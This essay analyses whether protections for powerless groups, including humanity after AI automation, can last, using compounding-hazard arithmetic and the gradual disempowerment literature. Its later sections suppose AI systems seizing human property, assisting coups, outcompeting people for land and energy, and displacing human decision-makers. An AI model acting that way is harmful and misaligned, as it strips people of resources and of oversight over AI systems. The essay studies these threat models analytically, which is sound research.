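# Whether protections for people without power can last: the argument from compounding risk

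## The argument and its five premises

The argument from compounding risk is about people who live well because others choose to treat them well, and who could do nothing if those others changed their minds. A conquered nation living under a treaty could be in this position, as could a deposed prince living on a state pension. According to the argument, such an arrangement will almost certainly end, even if it looks fairly safe in any given year, because small chances of loss add up. If the chance of loss is 1% a year, the arrangement has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. In recent years writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether all of humanity might end up in this position, once AI systems do the work, run the offices and fight the wars, and people live on what those systems produce.

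### Why institutions treat people well

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without a coup or a machine revolt. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, and gives two reasons. People steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also cannot run without people, which the paper suggests is probably the more important reason. Firms need workers, so money reaches workers (about 60% of US output has gone to labour for more than a century), and workers spend it on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order to shoot.

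If machines come to do these jobs better and more cheaply, the second reason disappears, and so does much of the first, because a strike by workers whom nobody needs is no threat. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AI systems could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. The trouble also spreads, because a company that no longer depends on people can spend its money on changing laws and opinions. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not be able to feed themselves.

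The support for this is historical, and more suggestive than conclusive. The authors cite Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their citizens for money and men. They also point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Duvenaud offered Saudi Arabia as perhaps the closest present-day case. He said the princes' many cousins hold paid posts that involve little work, and stand to lose them if they make trouble. He also gave the example of Norway, where a strong democratic government committed to sharing out the oil wealth, at least for the short and medium term.

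Norway is evidence against a crude version of the thesis, in which a government stops caring about its people as soon as it has another source of money. It is weaker evidence against a careful version, because Norwegians still vote, work and pay taxes. Nobody has yet observed a government that needs its people for nothing. Kulveit and colleagues more or less concede this when they say that governments' dependence on their people is hard to appreciate because we have never seen its absence.

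They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, or even grow much richer, by owning capital or receiving government payments, while their share of decision-making shrinks towards zero. Elections may continue, crime may fall and public services may improve. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich by the usual measures, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the supply chains that keep people alive. They compare people in the most extreme form of this outcome to cattle on an industrial farm.

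The argument from compounding risk starts from relative disempowerment, some versions of which sound pleasant. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a short profile of the problem, includes the possibility that people would flourish in a society that benevolent AI systems manage for them. Even if that happened, the question of how long it would last would remain.

Kulveit and colleagues think the danger would remain even if engineers built AIs that reliably follow instructions, because whoever gives the instructions has competitors. A firm that keeps people in its decisions loses ground to one that does not, and a government that insists on human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals. The AIs can all do exactly what their operators asked and still produce a result that none of the operators wanted. In an example from the 80,000 Hours profile, the AIs disobey no one, but when a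 company board tries to change course against their advice, the share price plummets because the AIs had the better business strategy.

The natural reply is that obedient AIs would also be excellent advisers and would warn people in time. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this is the biggest reason for hope, but he had two doubts. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as before the First World War, and governments may not let citizens have AIs that would help them organise against the government. The first doubt seems weaker, since the same advisers would presumably help with coordination too, but better advice wouldn't stop governments from restricting access to these AIs.

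### Leverage, goodwill and protection

In this argument, leverage is anything a group can withhold or threaten that others need or fear, such as labour, taxes, soldiers, votes, allies or force. A powerless population is a group with little or no leverage over those who decide how to treat it. Goodwill is willingness to treat a group well regardless of its leverage. A protection is a right, income, property claim or standard of treatment that a group actually has, whatever the written rule says. A cat kept in a warm home has a protection without having any legal rights. A pension that has lost most of its value to inflation is no longer much of a protection, even if the law granting it is still in force.

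A retired person who votes still has some power. She can vote against a government that cuts her pension, she usually pays some tax, and every worker who expects to retire is her ally. This matters because the economist Robin Hanson has used retirees as a model for humanity's future. In *Retiring Humans* (Overcoming Bias), he complains that people attribute retirees' safety to empathy and overlook the economic reasons for respecting property. Writing at Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan quoted Hanson's hope that ordinary humans would become "the retirees of this new world" and judged the argument much weaker than it looks.

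On the definitions above, Caplan has a point. Votes and younger people's self-interest help keep retirees safe, so retirees' safety is poor evidence about people who can count on neither. But Hanson imagines a future population of "ems", software emulations of human minds, and he told MIT IDE, the digital-economy initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that ems retire too. Working ems would then have a selfish reason to keep retirees safe, which an AI that never expects to retire would lack.

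An infant has no leverage over its parents and depends on their goodwill. It has some indirect leverage over the state, because its parents vote and would make trouble on its behalf. It needs goodwill for a couple of decades, until it grows up and gains leverage of its own. Infants as a class are a harder case for the argument, because every generation of them has been powerless and most parents have looked after them anyway. Natural selection explains much of this, since parents who did not care for their children left fewer descendants. Goodwill towards the powerless can evidently last a very long time where something keeps renewing it, but it is much less clear what would renew the goodwill of AI-run institutions towards people.

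The zoo animal comes closest to the condition the argument describes, since it cannot vote, quit or become a keeper. It earns money for the zoo, but this gives it no leverage because, like cattle, it cannot withhold its usefulness to get better terms. Goodwill is defined broadly here and includes the zoo's interest in ticket sales as well as the keeper's affection. It also covers the suggestion in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that AIs would leave human owners alone because seizing their property might upset capital markets. That motive is selfish, but it counts as goodwill because the humans do not control it.

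### The premises

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Dependence: the group's protection rests on goodwill, because the group has little or no leverage.
2. Standing risk: in each period there is some chance that the group loses a protection it still has. This chance is the hazard.
3. No sufficient decline: the hazard does not fall fast enough to leave a real chance of permanent safety.
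4. No recovery: the group does not regain what it loses.
5. Many periods: the future holds a great many of them.

Therefore the group will almost certainly lose its protection, and lose it for good.

The conclusion follows arithmetically from the other four premises, without the premise about dependence. But every group's protections face some risk every year, including those of voters, trade unions and armed nations, so the argument seems to show that nobody's rights can last. The answer has to be that a group with leverage can resist losing its protections and bargain to regain them afterwards, and that knowing this discourages others from trying to remove them. The dependence premise supports the premises about decline and recovery, which are much less plausible without it.

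The premise of standing risk is easy to accept, since hardly anyone would put the chance of loss at exactly zero. Kulveit and colleagues note that states have seized property and revoked rights before, and that institutions can change radically within a few years, even while they still depend on people.

But a standing risk does not by itself mean that a protection will eventually end. If the hazard were 1% in the first year and halved every year, the protection would have about a 98% chance of lasting forever. So a defender of the argument has to show that the hazard stays up or falls only slowly. This is a claim about how institutions age, and general pessimism about human or machine nature is not enough to establish it.

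The claim that lost protections cannot be recovered is stronger if people must win them back themselves than if those in power could choose to restore them. Duvenaud pointed out to 80,000 Hours that a worker who loses everything today can rebuild by working, whereas someone whose labour has no value has only their capital, and it is hard to see how they would regain it if they lost it. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". In their reading of history, systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed because they depended on people, and that correction would no longer operate. This suggests that people could not force their way back, but it leaves open whether those in power would let them back. If goodwill provided a protection once, it could do so again, and the forecast would then be for alternating periods with and without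 protection instead of a single permanent loss.

The premise that there will be many periods is the easiest to grant, provided that people survive and stay in the same dependent position. If a protection has a 1% chance of failing each year, its chance of surviving drops below 1% within five centuries. A period also need not be a calendar year. Hanson's ems typically run at 1,000 times human speed, and he told MIT IDE that their whole era might last only a year or two, after which something he could not predict would follow.

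### Where the argument comes from

Kulveit and colleagues supply the dependence premise and much of the case for no recovery, but they do not make the compounding step. They do not estimate the probability of losing good treatment in a given year or decade, or multiply such probabilities over a long future, in either the paper or its appendix. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch's forecast of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. That figure is a total for the whole process, and Critch attributes it to the automation of industry, not to a series of yearly risks.

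They argue from a trend, expecting the incentives to replace people to grow stronger and people to steadily lose influence. Risk compounds even without a trend, as long as each year carries the same small chance of a bad turn. The two arguments are compatible, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Someone who doubts that competition will push people out could still accept the compounding argument. And if competition will push people out within a few decades, there is little need to calculate the risk over centuries.

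Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, comes closest to stating the compounding step. While they were discussing AI-assisted coups, he said that there would be a lot of time in which one might occur, and that it would then be very difficult to undo, "a bit of a one-way gate". This remark includes both many periods and no recovery. A little later he doubted that AIs would go on owning no property "decade after decade, century after century". He gave no rate in either remark, and the first concerns a seizure of power, which can happen whether or not anyone's goodwill has faded.

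In the same interview, Duvenaud estimated a 70% to 80% chance that by 2100 the world will have lost almost everything he values. Spread evenly over 75 years, that is roughly 2% a year. But he did not derive his estimate from a yearly rate, and it covers sudden takeovers as well as gradual decline.

Duvenaud was much less sure when Wiblin asked the question that matters most here, which is why the profits of AI would not simply flow back to its owners. He said he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would fail to keep some small income for ever, and that it was plausible they would keep one. He called this one of the fuzzier parts of his account and agreed that keeping humans alive might be very cheap. But he worried that people would be in a very vulnerable position. In his main sketch of how things might then go wrong, land or energy becomes scarce after a long period of growth.

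The compounding argument only partly avoids this gap. It requires no account of how people would lose their income, only some chance each year that they will. But without such an account, it is hard to estimate that chance. A 1% annual risk makes the arithmetic easy, but nothing in the paper or the interview establishes it. If the risk were a constant one in 100,000 a year, people would have a 99.9% chance of keeping their income for a century, and a better than even chance of keeping it for 69,000 years.

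## How small chances of loss add up

Suppose a group's protection has the same chance p of failing every year, and that once it fails it stays lost. Its chance of getting through one year is 1 − p. To get through two years it has to survive the first and then the second, which has a chance of (1 − p) × (1 − p). After n years its survival probability is

S(n) = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Hazard per year | Survival over 100 years | Over 500 years | Over 1,000 years | Half-life |
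|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% | 69 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 693 years |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 6,931 years |

The half-life is the time by which the protection has an even chance of having failed. For a small hazard p, it is about 0.69/p (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Hazards of 1% and 0.1% a year might feel much the same to someone living under them, since at the lower rate most people would die of old age before seeing a failure. Over 1,000 years, the protection has almost no chance of surviving at 1%, but a better than one in three chance at 0.1%.

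By the same formula, for a protection to have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the hazard has to be about 0.01% a year, or one in 9,500. It would be very hard to tell from experience whether a protection was that safe. Someone who watched a hundred such protections for 95 years would expect to see one failure, and could easily see none or two.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, separates the risk of human extinction in one period, r, from the cumulative risk over N periods, which is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. He shows that a tiny change in the cumulative risk can require a huge change in the risk per period. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting another billion years, the risk of extinction has to be below about two in a million per century. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, though his formula comes out at 1.8.) The same reasoning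 applies to protections for people without power. The claim that they might last for ever is much stronger than it sounds, at least if the risk of losing them is constant.

### When the hazard changes

There is no particular reason why the hazard should be constant. If it is h₁ in the first period, h₂ in the second and so on, the survival probability is

S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

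where each h is the chance of loss in that period for a protection that has survived until then. What happens in the long run depends on the sum of the hazards. If they add up to a finite number, and none of them is 100%, the protection has some chance of lasting for ever. If the sum grows without limit, it has none.

The proof uses the fact that 1 − h is never more than e⁻ʰ. The survival probability is therefore never more than e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, so if that sum goes to infinity, the survival probability goes to zero. If the sum is finite, the hazards from some period onwards add up to less than one half. The chance of a loss in any of those periods cannot exceed the sum of their hazards, so a protection that gets that far has a better than even chance of never failing. It has some chance of getting that far, because only a finite number of periods come first and none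 of them is certain to end it.

A protection can start out in serious danger and still have a 50% chance of lasting for ever, if the risk shrinks fast enough. For example, if the chance of loss is 1/4 in the first period, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the chances of getting through each period are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. Multiplying these together gives the chance that the protection has lasted through one period, two periods, three periods and so on: 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and so on. After n periods the chance is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which approaches one half as n grows.

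If the hazards are instead 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chances of getting through each period are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. When these are multiplied, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of getting through all n periods is 1/(n + 1). That is about 1% after a hundred periods and 0.1% after a thousand, and it keeps falling towards zero. These hazards also shrink towards zero, but too slowly to leave any chance of lasting forever.

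So the premise of no sufficient decline can be true of a protection that gets safer every year. This makes the premise easier to defend than it looks, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming. If the same slow decline starts at 1%, with hazards of 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on, the survival probability after n years is 99/(99 + n). That is 50% after a century and 9% after 1,000 years, whereas a constant 1% hazard leaves 0.004% after 1,000 years. With the slow decline, the survival probability takes almost 10,000 years to fall to 1%. Loss is certain in the end in both cases, but someone who cares about the next thousand years would much rather have the declining risk.

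Lindy's law is the popular idea that the longer something like a technology or an institution has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which is about how long signals from alien technology might last, defines the law as expected remaining life equal to present age multiplied by some constant a. The hazard at age T is then (1 + 1/a)/T. If a is 1, a century-old protection can expect another century on average, and its hazard is about 2% a year. (Its chance of lasting another century is only one in four, because a few very long survivors pull up the average.) The hazard keeps falling as the protection ages, but too slowly for its sum over time to be finite, just as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on grows without limit. So even if institutions do age this well, which is an empirical question, none would be permanently safe.

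The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a similar rule for predicting how long things will last from their age alone. It assumes a hazard of 1/T, where T is the thing's current age, which gives it a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* finds little reason to adopt the rule, because most things have their own time scales, which a forecaster should take into account. People, for example, have a low death rate for decades, and then it rises rapidly. A protection could follow the same pattern, with a hazard that stays low while the people who granted it are alive and then rises.

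A hazard that falls quickly but stops at some minimum also fails the test. If the minimum is one in a million a year, the sum of the yearly hazards still grows without limit, but the protection's half-life from then on is about 693,000 years. Eventual loss on that timescale hardly seems a reason to worry.

### When nobody knows the hazard

The calculations so far assume that the hazard is known, but in practice it never is. Suppose the hazard is constant but equally likely to be 1% or 0.001% a year. Over 1,000 years, the protection will almost certainly fail if the hazard is 1%, and has a 99% chance of surviving if it is 0.001%, so its overall chance of surviving is about 50%. Putting the average hazard of about 0.5% into the formula gives a survival probability of 0.7%, which is far too low.

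Long survival is evidence that a protection has a low yearly chance of failing. Suppose there are 1,000 protections that look alike, half of them fragile, with a 1% chance of failing each year, and half robust, with a 0.001% chance. After a century, about 183 of the fragile ones and nearly all 500 of the robust ones are left, so a surviving protection has about a 73% probability of being robust, up from 50% at the start. After 500 years, the probability is over 99%. The share of surviving protections that fail each year drops from 0.5% at the start to 0.27% after a century and less than 0.01% after five centuries. It drops because most of the fragile ones have already failed, not because any individual protection has become safer.

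The economist Martin Weitzman found the same effect in interest rates. Economists discount future benefits, so a pound in 100 years is worth less than a pound today, but nobody knows the right rate for the distant future. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argued that economists should average the discount factors (what a future pound is worth today under each possible rate), not the rates themselves. A distant pound is worth almost nothing under the high rates, so nearly all of the average comes from the lowest rate. The effective rate, which is the rate implied by this average, therefore falls toward the lowest possible rate as the time horizon lengthens. He also showed that the speed of this fall equals the variance of the possible rates, each weighted by how much it still contributes to the average, so the effective rate falls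 faster when the possible rates differ more.

A discount factor at a constant rate has the same formula as a survival probability at a constant hazard, so Weitzman's result also applies to survival. His weights are the probabilities in the example above, such as the 73% after a century. Economists have argued about whether his averaging is right for interest rates, but for survival it follows from ordinary probability.

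If you have a 60% chance of receiving a reward, you should value the offer at 60% of the reward, as Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting*. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, explicitly connected hazards to discounting. If a reward has a known, constant chance of disappearing while you wait, you should discount it exponentially. People in experiments instead behave as though the hazard fell with longer delays. Sozou showed that this could be sensible for someone who does not know the hazard.

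Sozou assumed an exponential distribution over possible hazards, in which low hazards are more likely than high ones. Averaging over all of them gives a survival probability of 1/(1 + kt), where t is time and k is the average hazard. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the formula in this form. If k is 1% a year, the chance of survival is 50% after a century and 9% after 1,000 years. This curve is almost identical to the one for the hazards that began 1/100, 1/101, 1/102, so uncertainty about a constant hazard has nearly the same effect on survival as a hazard that slowly falls.

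Similarly, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 are the successive estimates of someone who starts out thinking that every hazard between 0% and 100% is equally likely, and who then learns only that the protection has survived each period. Statisticians call this method Laplace's rule of succession.

Cavatorta and Groom (2019) apply this reasoning to promises, which makes their work the closest of these to the subject of protection. They treat a promise's lack of credibility as a rate of decay, separate from ordinary impatience, and find that someone who takes it into account has a discount rate that declines with the length of the wait. If a state promises a permanent income but might be the kind of state that breaks its promises, most of the danger comes early, because a state that is still paying after 300 years is probably one that keeps its word.

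Uncertainty about the hazard is a serious problem for the argument from compounding risk, though it does not rescue every protection. If the annual hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001%, the chance of survival is 50% over 1,000 years, 18% over 100,000 and practically zero over a million. It stays above zero forever only if there is some chance that the hazard is exactly zero or will fall fast enough to have a finite sum. If a protection has a 10% chance of becoming permanently safe, for example, its survival probability can never drop below 10%. So a person who concludes that the group will "almost certainly" lose its protection has to be almost certain that the hazard will not fall fast enough, rather than just think this likely.

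Defenders of the argument have two replies. The first is that someone who says 10% should have a reason for it, since people could reach almost any conclusion if they could pick such numbers freely. The second, which seems statistically stronger to me, is that long survival is evidence of a low risk of loss only while conditions stay the same. A right that has lasted 300 years among people who could strike and vote gives little reason to expect a low risk once they can do neither.

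### Many actors

A protection can also depend on many parties, any of which could end it. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, raised this in his conversation with Guive Assadi about AI property rights. He suggested that even if it made no sense for any AI to seize what humans own, each might have a 0.5% chance of doing so anyway, and that one seizure could make others more likely. He did not say how many AIs there would be. If there were 200 and they acted independently, the chance that at least one would seize human property would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

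He did not say what period the 0.5% covers either. If it is a yearly figure, the chance of getting through five years without a seizure is less than 1%. If it covers an AI's whole working life, the danger depends on how often new AIs replace old ones.

The assumption of independence is doubtful too, because many AIs could be copies of the same model. If all 200 were copies that always acted alike, there would be only one decision, and the chance of a seizure would be 0.5%. With ten models and 20 copies of each, it would be about 5%. Correlation makes it less likely that any AI defects, but when one does, many others defect at the same time.

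Whether correlation between AIs is good or bad for humans depends on how many defectors it takes to end the protection. Assadi agreed that a first seizure would leave the others with less reason to hold back. In that case one defector may be enough, and correlation helps. But he also thought that AIs might police each other, since a seizure would undermine the property system they all use. Suppose they can contain up to nine defectors and the protection fails with ten. Among 200 independent AIs, the chance of ten or more defecting is about one in ten million. Among 200 identical copies it is still one in 200, because policing can't contain them if they all defect together. Filan added that it is hard to police whoever is in charge, and gave the example of Andrew Jackson, the US president who took the Cherokees' land.

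### Recovery and erosion

The formulas above all treat loss as final. Suppose instead that a protected group loses its protection with probability a each year, and that an unprotected group regains it with probability b. In the long run the two flows have to balance. If s is the share of time that the group spends protected, then s × a = (1 − s) × b, and so

s = b/(a + b)

With a loss rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 5%, the group is protected 83% of the time in the long run. That share falls to 50% if recovery is as rare as loss, and to 9% if the recovery rate is 0.1%. It reaches zero only if recovery never happens, so the premise of no recovery matters much more than it might appear.

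A future with some recovery could still be awful to live through. An unprotected spell lasts 1/b years on average, so a recovery rate of 1% means a century without protection, and most of the people who lost it would never see it return. The formula also assumes that the group survives long enough to recover. Suppose an unprotected group has a 5% chance each year of regaining its protection and a 0.5% chance of being wiped out. On average, ten out of eleven unprotected spells then end in recovery, and one ends with the group wiped out. With a loss rate of 1%, the group can expect 11 protected spells of about a century each. That is 1,100 years of protection, eleven times as much as it would have had without recovery, but the group is still eventually wiped out.

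Erosion can remove most of a benefit's value without any unlucky event. A benefit that loses 2% of its value every year is down to half after about 34 years and to 13% after a century, even if nobody ever repeals it. If it also has a 1% chance of being abolished each year, its expected value falls by about 3% a year and halves every 23 years.

What counts as a decline is somewhat ambiguous. If people's incomes grow by 1% a year while the economy grows by 3%, their share of the economy halves in about 35 years, even though they keep getting richer. Whether they have lost a protection depends on whether it was meant to secure a standard of living or a place in society. If others outbid them for land, that would be a loss on either view.

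### The same arithmetic applied to extinction

Writers on human extinction have debated this formula for years. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) at one in six by 2100. If every century carried that risk, the chance of catastrophe would reach 50% after about 380 years, and the chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years would be 16%.

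*High risk, low reward* sets out a simple model that Thorstad credits to Ord. Every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction, after which there is no more value. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one, and at 0.1% it is worth nearly a thousand. Thorstad concludes that if the risk stays high, saving humanity this century mostly just delays extinction a little. This is awkward for people who think that reducing the risk is enormously important because the risk is high.

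The way out is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the risk per century is r, the chance of reaching safety is (1 − r)ᴺ. At 20% per century, that is 64% for two centuries, 11% for ten and about one in 70,000 for fifty. Thorstad compares this to a person facing a 20% daily chance of dying, who has good reason to look forward to a long life if the danger lasts a weekend but might as well enjoy the time left if it lasts a year.

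A protection could go through a time of perils as well. Suppose the risk of losing it is 2% a year during an upheaval and 0.001% a year afterwards, perhaps because of lock-in. If the upheaval lasts 50 years, the protection has a 36% chance of surviving it, and then a 99% chance of lasting another 1,000 years. If the upheaval lasts 300 years, the chance of surviving it is only 0.2%, so the protection's long-term chances are poor however low the later risk is.

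Thorstad doubts that a lasting fall in extinction risk is coming. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser or more united, but he thinks such changes are far too small. Uniting all nations would at most make leaders care about twenty times as many people as they do now, since several nations already contain at least 5% of the world's population. He takes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In it, people spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. Under certain conditions, the risk then falls exponentially, which is fast enough for the hazards to have a finite sum, so humanity has a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

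In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption drives the risk. Thorstad objects that the danger comes mainly from new technology, and that each country may leave safety spending to the others. He sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, saying it raises too many other questions for one paper.

In Aschenbrenner's model, the people who would die in a catastrophe also decide how much to spend on preventing one, but people without power don't control the spending that protects them. As those in power get richer, they have more to lose from their own destruction, but no more to lose from cutting somebody else's pension. They could more easily afford to keep paying it, but we can't tell from the arithmetic whether they would, because that depends on their motives.

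## What sets the hazard, and how fast change raises it

So far a period has mostly meant a year. But somebody has to take away a protection such as a pension, and this usually happens after a change, such as a new ruler, a new technology, or a new idea about who deserves what. If the hazard comes from changes like these, a protection's chance of lasting depends on how much change it has to survive, and only indirectly on the number of years.

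Suppose a protection has a 1% chance of failing for every year's worth of change at today's pace. Its chance of surviving 50 years at today's pace is 61%. If change becomes ten times faster, those 50 years contain 500 years' worth of change, and the chance of survival drops to 0.7%. With a hazard of 0.1% instead of 1%, the same speedup lowers the chance of survival from 95% to 61%.

Faster change would probably raise only part of the hazard. If half of the 1% annual risk comes from things that would still happen at their usual pace, such as elections and old age, then tenfold faster change leaves the protections a 6% chance of lasting 50 years.

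### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI systems can do almost all the mental work of research, progress will more likely than not speed up tenfold. The science, technology and ideas expected by 2125 at the past century's pace would then arrive within ten years.

In their model, research effort drives technology, but two things slow progress: ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. To get a century of progress in a decade, total research effort has to grow about 600-fold. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, producing more than 300 years' worth of progress. A protection with a 1% hazard per year's worth of change would have a 5% chance of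 surviving 300 years' worth of change.

One objection is that research also needs laboratories, factories and drug trials, which extra thinking can't speed up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AIs would design far better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some experiments with simulations. But they also mention a less favourable model, which they credit to Phil Trammell. In this model, extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do in parallel. The same ten-million-fold increase then makes technology grow by about 20% a year, not far above the 15% that would count as a tenfold acceleration, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that the case "no longer seems clear" on these assumptions.

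More recent work leaves the pace just as uncertain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) could grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade, but that progress could equally run into limits by then. A tenfold acceleration is therefore a serious possibility, but too uncertain to assume when estimating a hazard.

Faster technological change also wouldn't speed up everything equally. If it did, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, history would take the same course in less time. But people can't think or talk ten times faster, and many institutions have fixed schedules. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to a century of normal technological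 change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. So for each source of hazard, we need to ask whether it would speed up with technology.

### New decision-makers

Goodwill belongs to particular decision-makers, and their successors may not share it. If each successor has a 5% chance of withdrawing a protection, the protection has an even chance of lasting through 13 or 14 of them. If each is a human who rules for 20 years, that is about 270 years. Faster technological progress doesn't obviously shorten this period. It might lengthen it, because rulers could stay in power longer if progress brings the much longer healthy lives that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for.

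A protection could fail much sooner if AI systems made the decisions and their operators replaced them every year. If each replacement carried a 5% risk of ending the protection, it would have an even chance of failing within 14 years. Official terms of office might then not show how often the real decision-maker changes. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects human politicians gradually to become "passthroughs" for AI advice. If so, the same president could stay in office while the AI system advising her changed several times.

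But frequent turnover is dangerous only if successors differ, and a new version of an AI may differ less from the old one than a prince does from his father. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a regime could keep a copy of a loyal model and restaff itself from that copy indefinitely. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) expects early choices about training and governance to leave lasting traces in later models. If such inheritance cut the chance of withdrawal to 0.05% per replacement, yearly replacement would be five times safer than a new human ruler every 20 years. Nobody knows what the real figure would be.

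### Competition that penalises the generous

Kulveit and colleagues expect that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that careful actors may also lower their standards to keep up. Either way, good treatment can disappear without anyone becoming less kind. Duvenaud thinks competition would force any governing party to disempower the population, and he doesn't particularly fear that one bad party will take power and keep it.

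Small differences in growth matter a great deal if they last. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the US economy had grown by 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020, instead of around 3%, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. If growth sped up everywhere, one country could overtake another sooner. This source of hazard therefore probably does increase as technology speeds up, because a generous state would have less time to notice that it was falling behind and respond.

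How much a state loses by being generous depends on what it gets in return. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why democracies emerged and lasted. It finds that rulers gained from sharing power because they needed willing soldiers and educated workers. Democracies also seem to have been better at handling information. If AI did the fighting, the work and the information handling, von Knebel argues, elites could lose by giving people political rights and gain nothing in return.

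The evidence that democracy helps economies is mixed. Von Knebel cites one study in which countries that became democratic gained about 20% in GDP per person, but the studies he reviews disagree about whether democracies innovate more. He also warns that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data. If democracy's economic advantage was small, automation has less to remove, and something else must have been helping to keep democracies going.

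Von Knebel also thinks that autocrats might keep providing basic services to consolidate their power, as the Gulf states do, and that such regimes might be the most stable of all. People would have lost their political rights but could keep a decent income for a long time. However, buying people's support makes sense only while popular opposition would be a problem, so this arrangement still depends on people having some leverage.

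That remaining leverage could also be dangerous to the people who have it. Duvenaud imagines a society in which 30% or 40% of people have no job and plenty of time to block roads. He thinks the state would collapse if it let them protest as effectively as people can today, so it would restrict their freedom. It would also have less reason to let people move around freely, since nobody would need them at work. On this view, the hazard might peak during the transition, when people can still cause trouble but are no longer useful.

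### A pledge dropped under competition

Competition recently loosened a commitment made by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this pledge in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026.

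In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explains the change by saying that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The contents page of the new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy by 26 May.

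This looks like the adjustment that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, in which a careful actor changes its rules because of less careful ones. It is a single case, picked because it fits, so it doesn't show how often that happens. The pledge was also a company's promise about its own conduct, and no powerless population depended on it. Anthropic still publishes commitments on risk reports and external review, and one could accept its argument that the world would have been less safe if it had paused alone.

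The case may also understate the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that a company faces a penalty for walking back its promises, even with a strong reason. Customers, employees and voters can help impose that penalty, but a powerless population can't. On the other hand, Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers by pausing, whereas keeping humans comfortable might cost a rich economy very little.

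### New moral views

A society could also stop protecting people because it no longer thinks they deserve it. Duvenaud worries that people will have to compete for sympathy with AI systems that are more interesting and charismatic than they are. The managers of a machine economy might sincerely believe that its resources should go to those systems rather than to people.

The last century gives some idea of how much moral views can change. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of changes includes universal human rights, decolonisation, feminism and animal rights, but also fascism and Maoism. Many of these changes protected people who had lacked protection, so a large amount of moral change could create or restore protections as well as endanger them. The list also suggests that a protection resting on today's moral views would have to survive views that nobody has thought of yet.

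Even a change for the better could leave humans worse off. If AI systems have morally important experiences, there will be a good case for giving them rights, perhaps including the right to vote. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a rule of one vote per AI instance would give most political power to whichever AIs copied themselves fastest. Humans could keep the right to vote and still become a tiny minority of the electorate.

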